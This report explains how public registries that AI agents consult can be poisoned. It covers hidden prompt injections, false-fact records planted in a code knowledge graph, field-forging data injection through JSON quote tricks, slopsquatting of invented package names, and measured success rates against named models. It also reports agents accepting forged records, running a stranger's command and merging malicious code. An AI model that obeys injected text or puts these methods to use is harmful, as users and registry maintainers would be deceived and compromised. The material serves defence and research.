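# Poisoning of public registries that AI agents consult as trusted data

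## What public registries are and why AI agents rely on them

A public registry is a shared database that people and software consult as the reference for some kind of fact. The Python Package Index (PyPI) lists code libraries that Python programmers can install. Company registers list firms with their directors and addresses, and domain records show who holds a web address. Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister project for structured data, holds statements about people, places and things. Each record in a registry is called an entry. Poisoning a registry means placing false or hostile content in it to mislead the people and software that rely on it.

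Software has looked things up in registries for decades, but it used little of what it found. A package installer needs a name, a version number, a download address and a checksum. An AI agent also reads the author's description of the library, and may pick the library because the description praises it.

### Agents, tool calls and the Model Context Protocol

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a registry search or an install command. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, adds that an agent keeps state over several turns, makes plans towards a goal and changes its surroundings through its tools. Because it can act through tools, an agent that reads a false claim about a package may install the package, whereas a chatbot would only give a wrong answer.

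A language model by itself only produces text. A tool call is a piece of that text, in an agreed format, that gives the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. Ordinary software around the model recognises the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Developers used to build a separate connection for every data source, and Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* offered an open standard to replace these custom connections. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server provides access to the data source, and a client is part of the application that runs the model. The client gets a list of tools from the server, the model selects one, and the client makes the call and returns the result. The current specification, the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call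 them by itself, based on the user's request and the context.

Developers now download MCP software kits more than 400 million times a month, four times the figure at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Automated builds inflate download counts, so a better sign of real lookups is agent traffic to Hugging Face's Hub, a public registry of AI models and datasets. Hugging Face began tracking this traffic in April 2026. By early June, it had counted 39,500 users of the coding agent Claude Code, with 48.6 million requests, and 34,800 users of OpenAI's Codex, with 36.4 million, according to its *Designing the hf CLI as an agent-optimized way to work* (2026). This traffic came through Hugging Face's own command-line program and Python library, neither of which needs MCP. The command-line program shows people a table cut to fit the screen but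 gives agents every field in full.

Agents consult registries because a model's training stops at some date and its recall of details such as version numbers is patchy, whereas a registry is current. Some registry operators encourage this use. In October 2025 Wikimedia Deutschland opened a search index that lets AI applications draw on Wikidata directly, and its *Toward Reliable Generative AIs* (2025) presented the index as a way to make language models more transparent and reliable. Wikimedia's *Wikidata MCP* also gives models tools for exploring and querying the database.

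### One lookup, step by step

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to find a library that extracts tables from PDF files and to add it to a project.

1. The model has the list of available tools in front of it, and produces a call to the registry search tool with a query such as "extract tables from PDF".
2. The client sends the call to the server, which passes the query to the registry.
3. The registry ranks its matches and returns a handful of entries.
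4. The server packs the entries into a result, and the client adds that result to the model's context, the text from which the model works.
5. The model compares the entries, settles on one and produces a second call, this time to the install command.
6. The client runs the command, perhaps after asking the user to confirm. The new code can then run with the user's permissions.

The Model Context Protocol specification provides for checks along this path, most of them optional. It requires servers to sanitise what their tools return, but only recommends that clients validate results before the model sees them and that a human always be able to refuse a call. The format checks it describes can confirm that a description is a string of text, but not that the description is true. The confirmation in step 6 helps only if the user knows something about the package that the agent does not.

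### The anatomy of an entry

The entry below is invented, with the package name deliberately left out. Its fields follow those in PyPI's *JSON API*, the interface software uses to read the index.

| Field | Invented value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Upload time | 30 November 2026, 09:14 | PyPI's clock |
| Checksum | A 64-character code | The uploaded file |
| Owner | acct_4471 | PyPI's account records |
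| Source link | A code repository | The author; PyPI can verify it at upload |
| Author | Document Tools Team | The author, unchecked |
| Licence | MIT | The author, unchecked |
| Description | "The maintained successor to the older library. Recommended for new projects." | The author, unchecked |

The upload time, checksum and owner are bound fields, which the registry sets itself or ties to an identity. The author writes the description as free text, and the author name and licence deserve no more trust than the description. The source link falls in between. PyPI's *Project Metadata* explains that a "verified" link shows only that the package owner controlled the address at upload. PyPI never repeats the check, so the link stays marked as verified even if someone else later takes control of the address.

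Bound fields, such as the checksum and owner, correctly identify the file and the account, but they don't show that either can be trusted. Even a malicious file has a correct checksum. The rest of the entry doesn't have to agree with the software, and PyPI warns that the metadata "does not necessarily match" the content of the uploaded files.

A person who visits the package's web page gets some help in telling these fields apart. PyPI (2026) is redesigning its project pages to label which data come from the index itself and which come from a maintainer and have passed a check. The changes are "entirely visual", though, and the documented response for software has no such labels. In shortened form, software receives something like this:

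```
{"author": "Document Tools Team", "license": "MIT",
 "description": "The maintained successor to the older library.
 Recommended for new projects.", "upload_time": "2026-11-30T09:14:00",
 "ownership": {"roles": [{"role": "Owner", "user": "acct_4471"}]}}
```

A conventional program would sort this into separate variables and could ignore the description. A model receives all of it as tokens, the short pieces of text it processes, in the same sequence as the user's request. This holds even for tools that return structured data, because the Model Context Protocol specification recommends that servers also send a plain-text copy for older clients. The field names remain in the text, and a model can take them into account, but an author can also put words that look like field names into a description.

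Developers do mark where text comes from. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the input as a single stream that tags divide into roles, such as user and tool. A tool tag covers the whole result, so a registry entry's upload time and its sales pitch fall into the same category. Chu gives the usual order of authority as developer, operator, user and, last, the environment, which includes all tool results. But Chu finds that most agents in practice treat the environment as highly trustworthy, and calls this pattern principal trust inversion.

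### Who writes entries

A lawful publisher writes about its own product or company under its own account. The bound fields in its entry point to the right party, but the publisher may still use the free text to make the product or company sound better than it is.

An impostor opens a new account and borrows someone else's reputation by using a similar name or mentioning a famous project in the description. PyPI shows the author's name exactly as the package supplies it, so an impostor can enter a respected developer's name. The owner field still shows the impostor's own account, so the trick works on readers who skip that field or don't know which account to expect. Most agents asked to find an unfamiliar library probably don't know which account to expect.

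An attacker can steal a legitimate publisher's password or access token and publish under the real account. The owner field, the strongest bound field in the entry, then shows the real publisher's name and makes the attacker's entry look trustworthy.

The usual editor of Wikidata or an open map is a volunteer who describes things that belong to other people. The edit history links each change to an account, but the account holder does not need to have any connection to the subject. Most of these editors are honest, but dishonest ones can make changes in the same way.

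### Hidden instructions and false facts

Hostile content comes in two forms. The first is a hidden instruction, which an agent reads as data and then obeys. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the simple example of a recruiter's system that scores job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV that tells the system to ignore its instructions and approve the application, and the system may comply. In a package entry, the natural place for such a line is the description, but a much shorter field can be enough. People have registered company names that contain code.

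The second form is the false fact, a planted claim with no instruction in it, so a filter that searches for commands will not detect it. If the library in the invented entry is not the successor to anything, its description is an attack of this kind. An agent that prefers maintained libraries to abandoned ones will choose the library, even though its reasoning is sound. Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) studied this form in *Oracle Poisoning* by planting records in a large database of code that agents query. They describe the agent as receiving "false facts, not false instructions".

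Both forms take effect when an agent reads the entry. In training-data poisoning, by contrast, the attacker plants content where a developer will collect it to train a model, and the damage ends up in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Chu points out that a payload in the weights can lie dormant through thousands of sessions until something triggers it. Correcting the source afterwards does not repair the model. Correcting a registry entry works much better, because the next search returns the corrected version, but it does not undo earlier effects. An installed package stays installed, and an agent with long-term memory may have saved the false claim and act on it weeks later. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues report that, as of May 2026, MITRE ATLAS, a widely used list of attacks on machine learning, covered poisoned training data but still had no separate category for data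 that a model looks up while it runs.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Hidden instructions resemble SQL injection, an older problem that engineers know how to solve. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly written website builds its query by joining its own command to whatever a visitor typed into a search box, so a visitor who types SQL can make the database run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The website sends the command with blanks in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, as values for the blanks. The database engine never interprets these values as commands, whatever characters they contain.

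David C argues that language models cannot enforce such a barrier. A database engine handles commands and data differently, but a model processes all its text the same way, by predicting the next token. Developers can make attacks harder by scanning for suspicious phrases, training models to give priority to the real instructions, or marking which passages are data. None of these methods gives the model a built-in separation between instructions and data. David C concludes that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully fix the vulnerability.

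Later work by Ye and colleagues supports this. They built probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state, and trained them on identical passages inside different role tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. When the models were then given text that sounded like a user but carried a tool tag, the probes mostly classed it as user text, which means the style outweighed the label. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. These results help explain why labels alone have not been enough, though they come from particular models, and a future design might keep its sources apart properly.

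The NCSC post instead proposes treating the model as a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf, and using ordinary code to limit what the model can do. One rule it cites would reduce a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. In the lookup above, an agent that read a stranger's package description would lose the right to install anything, so it could not complete its task. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports that the rule's author concedes it would severely limit agents.

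None of this bears on false facts. A database with flawless parameterised queries will store a false address as safely as a true one.

### A yardstick for the cost of an attack

Registries differ in what they charge, what they check and how fast they remove bad entries, so a common measure is useful. The expected number of wrong actions that one bad entry causes is

**N = q × T × r × a**

where q is the number of relevant agent queries per day, T is the survival time (the days before someone corrects or removes the entry), r is the share of those queries that return the entry, and a is the share of agents that act on it once they see it. Let C be the insertion cost: the fees, identity checks, labour and risk that the attacker bears to get the entry in and keep it there. The cost per wrong action is then C/N.

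With invented numbers, take 200 relevant queries a day, five days of survival, one query in ten returning the entry and three agents in ten acting on it:

200 × 5 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 30 wrong actions

If the insertion cost $60, each wrong action cost the attacker $2. If moderators had removed the entry after one hour, N would have been 0.25 and each wrong action would have cost $240. An identity check that raised the insertion cost to $600 would have raised the cost per wrong action from $2 to $20, but it would also have burdened every honest publisher. C includes failed attempts. If the registry blocks three out of four attempts and each costs $60, C is $240 and each wrong action costs $8.

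Good values for these quantities are hard to find. Registries rarely publish q, and totals like Hugging Face's can't be used in its place because they include uploads and every other kind of request. Survival times and insertion costs come mostly from attacks on people and ordinary software. The value of a comes from experiments, and Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues found that agents' trust in planted data varies widely with the wording of the question. Multiplying the four gives a rough estimate of what an attack could do, not a count of agents that went wrong.

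The measure also counts all wrong actions equally. That works for attacks meant to get a bad package installed many times, but an N well below one may be enough for an attacker who wants a single payment from one company.

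## How a false entry changes what an agent does

A false entry does damage only if an agent retrieves it, treats it as true and acts on it. In the yardstick above, r covers the first step and a covers the other two. Researchers have measured both, almost always in experiments with planted data. The exception here is a count of instructions that people had hidden on public web pages, which did not measure how agents in use responded to them.

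### Retrieval

The results in Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* roughly separate r from a. The researchers gave search agents 641 hard trivia questions and wrote a false document for each question, supporting a particular wrong answer. When they put the document straight into the search results, about 80% of the agents' answers matched the planted one exactly. When the agent had to find the document among more than 100,000 clean ones, the larger of the two models tested gave the planted answer 22.9% of the time. Less specific documents, each built around a single fact from the question, still worked 18.5% of the time.

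If the 80% figure holds whenever an agent sees the document, 22.9% implies that the search returned it for a little under a third of the questions. Most of the failed attacks therefore probably failed because the search didn't return the false document.

Agents that saw a false document ran fewer searches and reported more confidence in their answers, often without finding anything to support them. But the agents mostly couldn't answer these questions even with clean documents. The larger model got only 21.9% right, so it often had no correct answer for the planted one to replace. An agent with good information from elsewhere may be harder to mislead.

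In a registry, r depends on the kind of lookup. An agent that asks for one package by its exact name gets that package, so r is close to 1 if an attacker controls the entry. An agent that searches by description sees a ranked list, where a false entry competes with legitimate ones.

True entries retrieved alongside a false one give an agent only limited protection. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked five agents to judge factual claims using ten retrieved passages per claim. With no false passages, 7.9% of the verdicts were wrong. One false passage in ten raised that to 40.2%, and five in ten to 57.9%. False passages in the flat style of a news agency misled the agents more often (54.8%) than formal ones full of citations (42.4%) or rumours (36.9%), and most registry entries are already written in a flat style. The five models date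 from 2024, so the exact rates are out of date.

Zhan and colleagues also planted fake academic papers whose references formed loops. GPT-4o entered these loops in 94.6% of runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25.3%, and most agents wasted about half their permitted steps there. The attack only requires an agent to follow links, not to believe anything false. Registries contain many links, such as package dependencies, but the researchers did not test those.

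### Oracle Poisoning: false records in a working database

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues used a production knowledge graph for their Oracle Poisoning experiments. A knowledge graph is a database that stores things as nodes and the relations between them as edges. This one had about 42 million nodes describing functions, packages and other parts of a large body of software. Agents queried it through MCP to answer questions about the code.

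The formal definition is short. Let G = (V, E, P) be the graph, with nodes V, edges E and properties P. An agent A reads the graph through a tool protocol T and reaches the conclusion C = A(T(G)). The attacker changes the graph to

**G′ = (V ∪ Vₚ, E ∪ Eₚ, P′)**

where Vₚ and Eₚ are planted nodes and edges and P′ includes altered properties. The attack succeeds if A(T(G′)) ≠ A(T(G)) and the agent's reasoning over G′ is internally consistent. Because of the consistency condition, someone who reviews the agent's reasoning but not its data will find no mistake in it.

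Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues list five preconditions, and consider any system that meets all of them potentially vulnerable:

1. Agents query a structured data store.
2. An attacker can write to it, typically because tool connections share one set of database credentials.
3. The store does not track where individual entries came from.
4. Agents treat query results as ground truth.
5. Nobody checks the store against the authoritative source, which in this case is the code itself.

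The main scenario was a security review in which the agent had to say whether a program cleaned up user input before passing it to a database, which would protect against SQL injection. Before the poisoning, the agent looked for the function that handled user requests, found no record of it, and answered, "I cannot confirm that input sanitisation exists on this path."

The researchers then added three nodes: a request handler, a function that cleans input, and a function that runs the database query, linked in that order. The cleaning function does not exist in the real code. The agent now followed the chain, found the cleaning function, and concluded that the risk "appears to be mitigated". In a follow-up, it searched the team's work records and found no trace of the function, but dismissed the gap because "not all code changes are tracked in work items".

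In another scenario, closer to a package registry, the researchers planted a record of a software library at version 99.0.1, with a download address the attacker controlled. When asked for the latest version, the agent reported 99.0.1, the highest number on record.

### How nine models responded

The main test asked nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the security question 30 times each. One trial timed out. In the other 269, the model accepted the planted function as real protection. The package scenario gave the same result in all 270 trials. The scoring slightly favored the attacker because it counted six answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 that accepted the claim but added caveats. Counting those separately would put that model at 80%. The tool in the main test returned the same planted records whatever the agent asked for, but repeating the test with a live poisoned database gave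 matching results.

Acceptance depended heavily on how the question was worded. The prompt told the model to check the graph and answer yes or no, which left little room for doubt. When the researchers instead asked three of the models for an open-ended security analysis of the same function, acceptance fell to 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6.9% for GPT-5-mini and 55.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues argue that direct questions are more common in practice. An agent deciding whether to install a package faces something closer to a yes-or-no question than an open-ended one, but nobody has measured the mix of questions that working agents ask.

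The quality of the forgery also mattered. Three models rejected every record with a suspicious name and accepted 15% to 32% of records that had a sensible name but a visible flaw, such as the wrong file extension. When the names followed local conventions and the records cited OWASP, a well-known software security organisation, the models accepted all of them. They mostly resisted planted examples of insecure code, accepting 0% to 20%. They recognised the code as bad, and presumably would have done so wherever it came from, but a false owner or release date contains no comparable sign that it is wrong.

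The results suggest that small changes in how a false record is delivered can flip whether a model accepts it. GPT-5.1 accepted the record in 0% of trials when the researchers pasted it into the user's message, and in 100% when the same data came through a tool. Models did not consistently trust tools more than pasted text, according to other results in the same paper. When the planted names carried an odd test prefix, GPT-5.1 accepted the pasted version every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always accepted pasted data in a separate test, yet in one set-up it accepted plain text from a tool in only four trials out of ten. When the tool returned JSON, the structured format most registries use, acceptance rose to 100%. Anyone testing an agent should therefore send the data through the tools the agent will really use.

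### The defences

| Defence | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access for agents' tool connections | Closes the direct write route by design | Leaves other write paths open |
| Showing the agent earlier and current snapshots | Exposed newly created nodes | Models still accepted 97% to 100% of altered properties on existing nodes |
| Asking whether an attacker could have planted one named record | Models caught 97% to 100% of false records | Somebody must already suspect that record |
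| Asking for a general critical review | Models raised as many doubts about clean data as about poisoned data | Cannot tell the two apart |
| Stricter system prompts, such as an order to verify all tool responses | No measurable effect | Models acknowledged the order, then accepted the data |
| A second tool that searches the source code | Acceptance fell from 100% to between 0% and 25% | Only ten trials per model, with a clear contradiction to find |

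The paper also discusses audit logs, which would help only after the fact, and signed records of origin, which it leaves untested.

Stricter prompts probably failed where the second tool succeeded because telling an agent to verify a record doesn't give it any means of doing so. When the source code search came back empty, the agent had new evidence, and most answers either pointed out the contradiction or rejected the record. Finding nothing in a less relevant place, such as the work records in the earlier follow-up, did not have this effect.

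### What carries over to public registries

This was an internal graph that any authenticated tool session could write to. Public registries work differently. A stranger can add a new package to PyPI but can't alter someone else's without taking over an account. Wikidata lets strangers change existing records but keeps a public history of who changed what. So the second precondition holds only in part, and the third often fails.

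Read-only access, the strongest defence for an internal graph, doesn't protect a public registry. It works on an internal graph because the attacker and the agent use the same connection. On a public registry, the attacker submits entries as an author through the ordinary write path, so restricting the agent doesn't stop them.

The models would probably also accept plausible structured records from other registries, since their acceptance depends on how the record looks and how the user phrases the question. Cross-checking would help only where the second source is independent. The attacker in this experiment would have had to get past code review to plant matching evidence in the source code. But a package's author usually controls its description, linked repository and project website, so an agent that compares those three gets no independent confirmation.

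Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues did not give the same records to human reviewers. People might well have accepted them too.

### Looking it up again

In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) changed the results that tools returned during data analysis tasks but left the underlying tables intact, so agents could still find the right answer by checking the tables. For example, a tool might report the highest revenue correctly but attach it to the wrong shop. Across 118 tasks and three agent frameworks, success rates fell by 26 to 39 percentage points from a baseline of 92–99%.

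In one set of runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, the false result appeared only once, and later calls returned clean data. A single attempt succeeded on 89% of tasks. Running the task a second time, with no mention of errors, raised the success rate to 100%. When the second run was given the first answer and told to verify it, the rate was only 90%, perhaps because the wrong answer anchored the second run.

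Tao and Yin then controlled the evidence available for the second look. When the evidence was clean, 48 out of 48 fresh attempts and 47 out of 48 reviews reached the right answer. When it was still fully corrupted, no fresh attempt or review did. A false registry entry resembles the second condition because every lookup returns the same text until someone corrects it. Querying the registry again therefore takes more work and may make the agent more confident, but it provides no new information.

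### Free text that passes for a bound field

The false values discussed so far were in fields where an agent would expect to find them. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker who controls only the free text can often make a model misread that text as a bound field. This undermines the advice to ignore the description and look at the owner.

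They split the agent's data into a trusted part, D_T, which a tool or service generates, and an untrusted part, D_U, which outsiders can write. The attacker adds text D_A to the untrusted part. With I as the instructions, the attack works if

**LLM(I, (D_T, D_U + D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T + D_A, D_U))**

The model responds almost as it would if the attacker's text were part of the trusted data. The agent keeps working on the user's task, but with a forged author, sender or identifier.

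The trick exploits the punctuation that separates fields. JSON puts quotation marks around each value. If someone types a quotation mark inside a description, the software adds a backslash before it, and a conventional program then treats it as part of the description. A language model has no such rule and may treat the quotation mark as the end of the field. The text after it can then look like a new record with a different owner. The imitation doesn't have to be close. With GPT-5.2, dollar signs in place of quotation marks worked 38.8% of the time, compared with 41.8% for the standard version.

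Choi and colleagues measured how often false data made a model return what the attacker wanted, using 157 test cases modelled on emails, calendar events, shared files, GitHub discussions, paper reviews and web pages. Across six models, attacks succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of trials on JSON data and 33.3% to 100% on web pages. Fake records with a complete structure succeeded much more often than loose fragments, which worked in 11.8% to 20% of trials.

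The researchers also tried the attack on products. A fake product review made browsing agents, including Claude in Chrome, mistake a "Buy Now" button for a link to more reviews. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI mistook a stranger's comment on GitHub, the code-hosting site, for a project maintainer's fix and ran the command in it. In another test, the same three agents merged a malicious code change because its description contained a fake record of a review. The coding agents asked the user for approval first, but their explanation repeated the misreading. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have acknowledged the reports.

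In simulated office, banking and travel tasks, 49.1% of 108 data injection attacks succeeded against an agent running GPT-5.2 without extra defences, compared with 0.2% of 935 attacks that used hidden instructions. A filter trained to recognise injected instructions caught none of the 108 data injection attacks. A second model that checked whether the agent's actions still matched the user's request lowered their success rate only to 45.4%, since the actions did match the request.

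Some defences did better. Adding a random code to each field name, so that outsiders could not predict the names, cut the attack success rate to 28.7% and barely affected ordinary work. Most of the attacks that still worked added a fake item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as a set of transactions to add up. A registry search result is also a list, so this weakness could matter for agents comparing packages. Software that blocked actions outside a set policy cut the rate to 22.2%. Only strict tracking of where values came from stopped every attack, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

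These tests used GitHub comments, where GitHub sets the author's name and a stranger writes the text. Registry entries also combine information set by the registry with text written by strangers, but none of the tests used a package index or a company register.

### Hidden instructions under sustained attack

Models now resist hidden instructions far better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports the largest public test, a competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues ran with several AI companies and with government institutes from the UK and the US. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In each scenario, a participant could fill in one piece of outside text, such as an email, a file or part of a web page. To succeed, the text had to make the agent take a specified harmful action. In almost all scenarios, the agent's final answer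 also had to show no sign of that action.

Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attempts succeeded 4.82% of the time against agents that called tools, the category closest to a registry lookup, compared with 3.13% against agents operating a graphical interface and 2.51% against coding agents.

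Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on what an attack can achieve in a single turn, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Someone writing a package description has neither advantage. However, the rates also include every clumsy first draft, which a serious attacker would discard.

### Why a low rate can still matter

In the invented example from the previous section, agents read the bad entry 100 times and acted on it 30% of the time, which gave 30 wrong actions. If they acted on it only 0.5% of the time, there would be an average of 0.5 wrong actions per 100 reads. That would deter most attackers who want many wrong actions, but perhaps not one who wants a single payment.

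The bigger problem is that 0.5% is the success rate of drafts, and an attacker can test drafts in private, at no risk, and publish only one that works. At that rate, the first success takes about 200 attempts on average. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. A low success rate per attempt therefore adds labour to the insertion cost C, but it is a poor guide to a, which could be nearer one half for a tested attack on a known task. Those 100 readings would then produce about 50 wrong actions.

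Attacks that work on one model can also work on others. The 44 that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models. Attacks that had worked against the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. This helps someone poisoning a public registry, who can't know which model will read the entry and would do best to practise on the most resistant one available.

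According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack got through Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, ten attempts in 33.6% and a hundred in 63%. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 38% of the time, and at least one of a hundred 99% of the time. The shortfall at a hundred suggests that some scenarios keep resisting however often the attacker tries.

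### Where newer models resist

An agent's resistance to attack depends on its setting as well as its model. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt against the same model succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the attacker succeeded at least once within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

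Later models have improved on this. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded across 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external test of the same kind.

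These gains are in resisting planted commands. GPT-5.2 was almost immune to those but still accepted forged data about half the time. The models in the false-fact and data injection experiments above are all older than Opus 5, so newer ones may do better there too. But even a model that has learned to disregard commands in data still has to use the data itself, because the user has asked it to look something up.

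### Instructions already on the open web

People plant instructions for AI systems on real web pages. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about 1.2 billion web addresses collected in October 2025 for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of such instructions, then checked the matches. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight pages in a million. The search would have missed unfamiliar wording and most other languages, so the true number is higher. They also cite a Google analysis in which malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

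Site operators placed 80.6% of the instructions. Another 17.6% appeared in material that outsiders publish on a platform, such as job advertisements. This material is the closest parallel to a registry entry. The remaining 1.8% came from comments and similar contributions. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387 instructions. Many of these are meant to make scrapers output rubbish, forbid the reuse of content, or expose automated visitors. About 1,500 are meant to improve the standing of a product, a source or a job candidate, and only 13 are meant to extract secrets.

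The instructions also tend to stay up. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already carried an instruction then. About 70% of the instructions are in parts of the page that a browser never displays, so nobody has much reason to remove them.

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the planted instructions work by having 13 models summarise pages containing 100 of them. The models followed the instructions in about 1.6% of 5,200 runs. In a handful of cases, a model warned about the instruction but still obeyed it. Models complied in 3.9% of runs when they received the page as plain text (8% for small models), and in 1.1% when the page kept its HTML. Markup gives a model some sign that a passage was hidden or out of place. A registry description usually reaches an agent as a plain string, without those signs.

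## Package names that nobody has registered

If agents ask for a package that does not exist, whoever registers its name first decides what those agents install. The attacker does not have to alter an existing entry or compete with one in a search. Missing names come mainly from language models, which sometimes invent package names when they write code, and from documentation, which sometimes contains a name that its author misspelled, abandoned or never published.

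### How a name becomes running code

The usual commands for installing a package, `pip install` for Python and `npm install` for JavaScript, need nothing but a name. The program that carries out the command, the package manager, then does roughly the following:

1. It requests the entry for that exact name from the registry, which is PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript.
2. If there is no entry, the registry returns error 404, "not found", and the installation stops.
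3. If there is one, the package manager picks a version, normally the newest that suits the user's system.
4. It downloads the file, compares it with the checksum in the entry, and repeats the process for every other package that this one depends on.
5. The package's code runs. Some packages run code of the author's choosing during installation, and others run when a program first loads them.

No step checks whether the package is the one the user had in mind, and a malicious file passes the checksum test like any other. When someone requests a nonexistent package, the only protection is the 404 error in step 2, which disappears as soon as anyone registers the name. Anyone with an email address can register one, as Churilov notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026). Uploads are free, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews a new user's first upload.

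Human approval may not offer much protection. In *npx Confusion*, the security researcher Charlie Eriksen describes following the official instructions for a database library in July 2025. The instructions used `npx`, a command that downloads an npm package and runs it immediately, but it returned a 404 because nobody had published the package. If somebody had, `npx` would have shown the package's name and version number and asked whether to proceed. Eriksen would have said yes, and he points out that nothing in that prompt distinguishes malware from a legitimate tool.

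### From typing errors to invented names

Attackers were exploiting package names long before AI models wrote code. In typosquatting, they register a name that differs from a popular package's name by one or two characters and wait for someone to mistype the original. *Package security problems for AI agents* (2026) argues that agents make this worse because they look packages up without a human there to notice a wrong name.

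Many companies write packages for internal use and give them names that do not exist on the public registry. In a dependency confusion attack, which the researcher Alex Birsan made public in 2021, an outsider publishes a package under one of those names. A package manager that checks both the private and public sources may then install the public package, often because its version number is higher. The attacker must first learn the private name, for example from a leaked file, but does not need anyone to mistype it.

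In slopsquatting, the attacker gets the package name from an AI model. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term, a blend of "AI slop" and "typosquatting", in April 2025, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026). The attacker asks a model ordinary programming questions and registers any package names in its answers that don't exist. Other people who ask similar questions may get the same names. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with the model or contact a victim.

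### How often models invent names

*We Have a Package for You!* (2025) reported the first large measurement. Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages in the commercial models' output did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%. The output of all 16 models contained 205,474 different names of nonexistent packages.

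Churilov repeated the study in April 2026 with five newer models and the same prompts. About half of the roughly 40,000 prompts came from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest. Half asked for Python and half for JavaScript. Each model answered each prompt once, which gave 199,840 answers, excluding a handful that were missing.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers with an invented package |
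|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

The five models did about as well as the best commercial models of 2024. The large gap between open and closed models has disappeared, at least for DeepSeek, the only open-weight model in the group. The models now do worse in Python than in JavaScript, the opposite of what Spracklen and colleagues found. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate in one column and the lowest in another because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of prompts, and an answer without code can't include a package name.

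To check whether each package existed, Churilov looked up its name through two separate interfaces per registry, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart on 7 and 8 November 2026. A name counted as absent only if all four checks returned a 404, and as unknown if the checks disagreed. For names that did exist by November, Churilov compared the package's creation date with the time of the model's answer in April. If the package was created after the answer, Churilov counted the name as an invention that somebody had since registered.

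A Python package can have one name for installation and another inside the code. Programmers install Pillow, an image library, but write `import PIL` to use it, so a simple count would treat `PIL` as an invented name. Churilov discarded such names when they appeared only in import lines and a public list linked them to a real package. If a model told the user to *install* the import name, Churilov still counted it, because the package manager would fetch whatever was registered under that exact name. The list covers only about 1,150 common cases, so the count probably still includes a few correct imports. Churilov's software could also undercount invented names, because it recognised only two forms of install command.

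How often a model invents package names also depends on the request. In Churilov's data, invented packages made up 2.3% to 3.1% of mentions in answers to the Stack Overflow questions and 4.8% to 5.4% in answers to the machine-written questions. Hillah and colleagues found almost no invented packages when they gave six models 189 tasks from BigCodeBench, a set of programming exercises built around well-known libraries. They had to add 100 prompts about obscure or made-up libraries to get enough examples to study, and they call slopsquatting a "tail-risk problem".

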